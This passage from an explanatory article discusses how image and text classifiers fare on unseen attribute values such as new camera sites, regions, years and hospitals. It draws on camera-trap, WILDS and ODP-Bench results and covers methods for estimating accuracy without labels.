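The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues helps identify what goes wrong because they tested both full photographs and images cropped to the animal. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 sites.

| Images | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full photographs | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
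| Cropped, using the most confident prediction in each burst | 7.06% | 15.77% |

Cropping cut the difference in error between new and familiar sites from about 22 points to 11, so the wider surroundings probably matter. But the error at new sites was still more than twice as high. A crop keeps some background, along with the effects of lighting, viewing angle and camera type (some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash). A new site changes several attributes at once, and cropping removes only part of that change.

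Training on more photographs from the same sites helped only a little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images per site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needs about 10,000 training examples to match, at new sites, the error rate it reaches with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is very rough, because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes.

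Detecting animals transferred to new sites much better than classifying them. Beery and colleagues trained detectors to draw a box around each animal, and one had a mean average precision of 77.1% at familiar sites and 70.2% at new ones. Using the most confident detection in each burst of images raised these figures to 84.8% and 84.1%. A detector only needs to distinguish animals from their surroundings, which may require less detail than distinguishing a bobcat from a cat.

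*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes using a general animal detector everywhere and training a new species classifier for each region on a smaller set of labelled images. It notes that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because both the backgrounds and some of the species are new. Core features can help with the new backgrounds but not with the new species.

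Moving a model between regions is still a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed for geographical shift and evaluates it on camera-trap photographs from the African savanna (46 classes) and the American Southwest (16 classes), which differ in vegetation and climate. Such benchmarks measure how badly a model does when the region changes, but not how many conservation projects use a model outside the region it was trained for.

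### New values that do little harm

Some new attribute values cause few errors. Koh and colleagues trained a model on 53,277 driving images, all from New York, and tested it on images from California. The model predicted whether each of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, was present. Its average accuracy was 87.9% on other images from New York and 86.9% on the images from California.

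The result is specific to this task. Recognising that a picture contains a car is easier than drawing an accurate box around it, and Koh and colleagues note that earlier studies found larger drops for detection and segmentation on the same driving dataset. Average accuracy can also hide errors on rare objects. Most pictures probably contain no bicycle, for example, so a model that always answers "no bicycle" would be right most of the time. The small drop is reassuring about this test, but it doesn't show that a self-driving car would be safe in a new state.

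Koh and colleagues trained a language model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013, then tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It scored at most 1.1 points lower in any year than a model trained on reviews from the later years. The test years were unseen attribute values, but the words people use for praise and complaint evidently changed little.

The effect of new product categories on accuracy varied. A model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics was 75.2% accurate on clothing reviews, while one trained on clothing reviews was 83.0% accurate. For pet supplies, the figures were 76.8% and 78.8%. In most other categories, the difference was small or absent, but some of the models trained on the category itself had much less training data, which could hide a drop.

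In the same experiment, Koh and colleagues compared training on the four categories with training on the same number of reviews from books alone. The broader training set gave higher test accuracy in 20 of 23 unseen categories, by up to 4.2 points. It included none of those 23 categories, so the gain did not come simply from training on them. The model probably learned to rely less on expressions that people use only about books.

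In practice, broader data collection reduces the share of future inputs with unseen values, and it can improve predictions on inputs whose values are still unseen. The amount needed varies. In the camera-trap study, performance at new sites hardly changed as the number of training sites rose from two to ten, although Beery and colleagues expected a much larger number to narrow the gap. iWildCam has more than 200 training cameras, and its gap is still 16 points. Web-scale pretraining extends coverage further, mainly for conditions that are common online.

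### Shifts that occur together

A deployment rarely changes only one attribute. Each camera site in the study by Beery and colleagues had its own mix of species, so moving to a new site changes the class frequencies as well as the background, even though the overall mix was similar across the two groups of sites. The model then has to handle class imbalance, new combinations of animal and background, and entirely new backgrounds at the same time.

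These changes can make each other worse. On the satellite images in WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that performance did not differ between regions until they also tested on later years. Testing on new regions and new years separately might therefore miss the failure. The effect is not universal, since in their main Amazon dataset performance varied by similar amounts between users whether or not the users were new.

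In medicine, the relation between image and label can also change. Koh and colleagues mention changes in clinical procedures and in the definition of a label. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, some scans that used to count as positive become negative. This resembles the two labelling rules that agree on the training data but disagree on snow. No feature of the scan can be core under both definitions, so the hospital has to provide new labels or tell the model about the new definition.

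Many deployments with an unseen attribute value would also involve rare groups, changed class frequencies or new classes, and an error at a new site may have any of these causes. Counting all such deployments would therefore overstate the importance of attribute generalisation as a separate problem. The available studies support the claim that unseen values are routine when a model moves to new sites and sometimes cause large losses, which is weaker than the claim Yang and colleagues make.

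### Predicting failure without labels

If nobody can say in advance how much a new site will lower a model's accuracy, a hospital can still try to detect the drop before relying on the model. Hospitals usually have plenty of their own scans but few expert labels for them, so several methods try to predict accuracy from the unlabelled images alone.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on new images using labelled validation images from the familiar distribution. Suppose the model classifies 90% of the validation images correctly. ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed, say 0.7. If only 60% of the new images exceed 0.7, ATC predicts an accuracy of 60%. Another approach measures how often different models agree on the new images, on the assumption that models tend to agree when they are right.

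In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores for a set of models and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

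At least 11 of the datasets involve attribute values absent from the task's training data. Five come from WILDS, including iWildCam and Camelyon17. The other six leave whole domains out of training, such as contexts in NICO++ or camera sites in TerraIncognita (TerraInc). The table compares five of the 11 with CIFAR-10-C, whose test images have artificial damage such as noise.

| Dataset | What is new | ATC | Agreement | Average of ten methods | Effective methods |
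|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.746 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Contexts | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.705 | 9 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batches | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.305 | 6 |
| iWildCam | Camera sites | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.328 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.185 | 2 |
| TerraInc | Camera sites | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.157 | 0 |

The averages are somewhat too low as a summary because one method, MDE, ranked the models in roughly reverse order on most datasets. Its correlation on NICO++ was −0.777. Reversing its scores would make it useful there, but its correlation on Camelyon17 was already positive, so a user would have to know whether to reverse the scores for a given dataset.

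Prediction without labels seems to work for some unseen values and fail for others. No method was effective for new camera sites on either dataset, iWildCam or TerraInc. On Camelyon17, models that agreed more with each other tended to be less accurate, perhaps because they made the same mistakes on the new hospital's images. Two other methods passed the threshold on Camelyon17, with correlations of 0.747 and 0.796, but neither was effective on the camera datasets, so a hospital could not have known beforehand to trust them.

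Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because its contexts change what the images look like more than how the images relate to labels. Differences between the models probably don't explain the contrast with TerraInc, since the models for both datasets started from the same six combinations of architecture and pretraining.

The lowest averages in the benchmark come from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, but these are not cases of unseen attribute values. Yu and colleagues used the worst group as the test set, and in Waterbirds that group, waterbirds on land, appears in training. Testing on a single group also distorts the scores from one method, COT, which compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the validation data. If every test image shows a waterbird, a perfect model predicts "waterbird" every time. That mix is very different from the validation mix,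 so COT gives the model a poor score, which would explain COT's correlation of −0.960.

To decide whether a model is good enough to use, a hospital needs an estimate of its accuracy. Estimates can be far off even when their correlation with true accuracy is 1. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, and a method predicts 80%, 85% and 90%. The method ranks the models correctly, which helps in choosing between them, but every prediction is at least 20 points too high.

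Developers can get such an estimate before deployment by holding out some of the sites they already have. Koh and colleagues chose their models using validation data from sites that were in neither the training set nor the test set, and found that performance on these sites was generally a good estimate of test performance. This only works if the next site differs from the training sites in similar ways to the held-out sites. A developer with data from five hospitals has few chances to check this.

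A small labelled sample from the new site is more direct. If a hospital labels scans from 100 randomly chosen patients and the classifier gets 70 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 78%. That interval is wide, but the hospital could still detect a fall as large as the one on Camelyon17.
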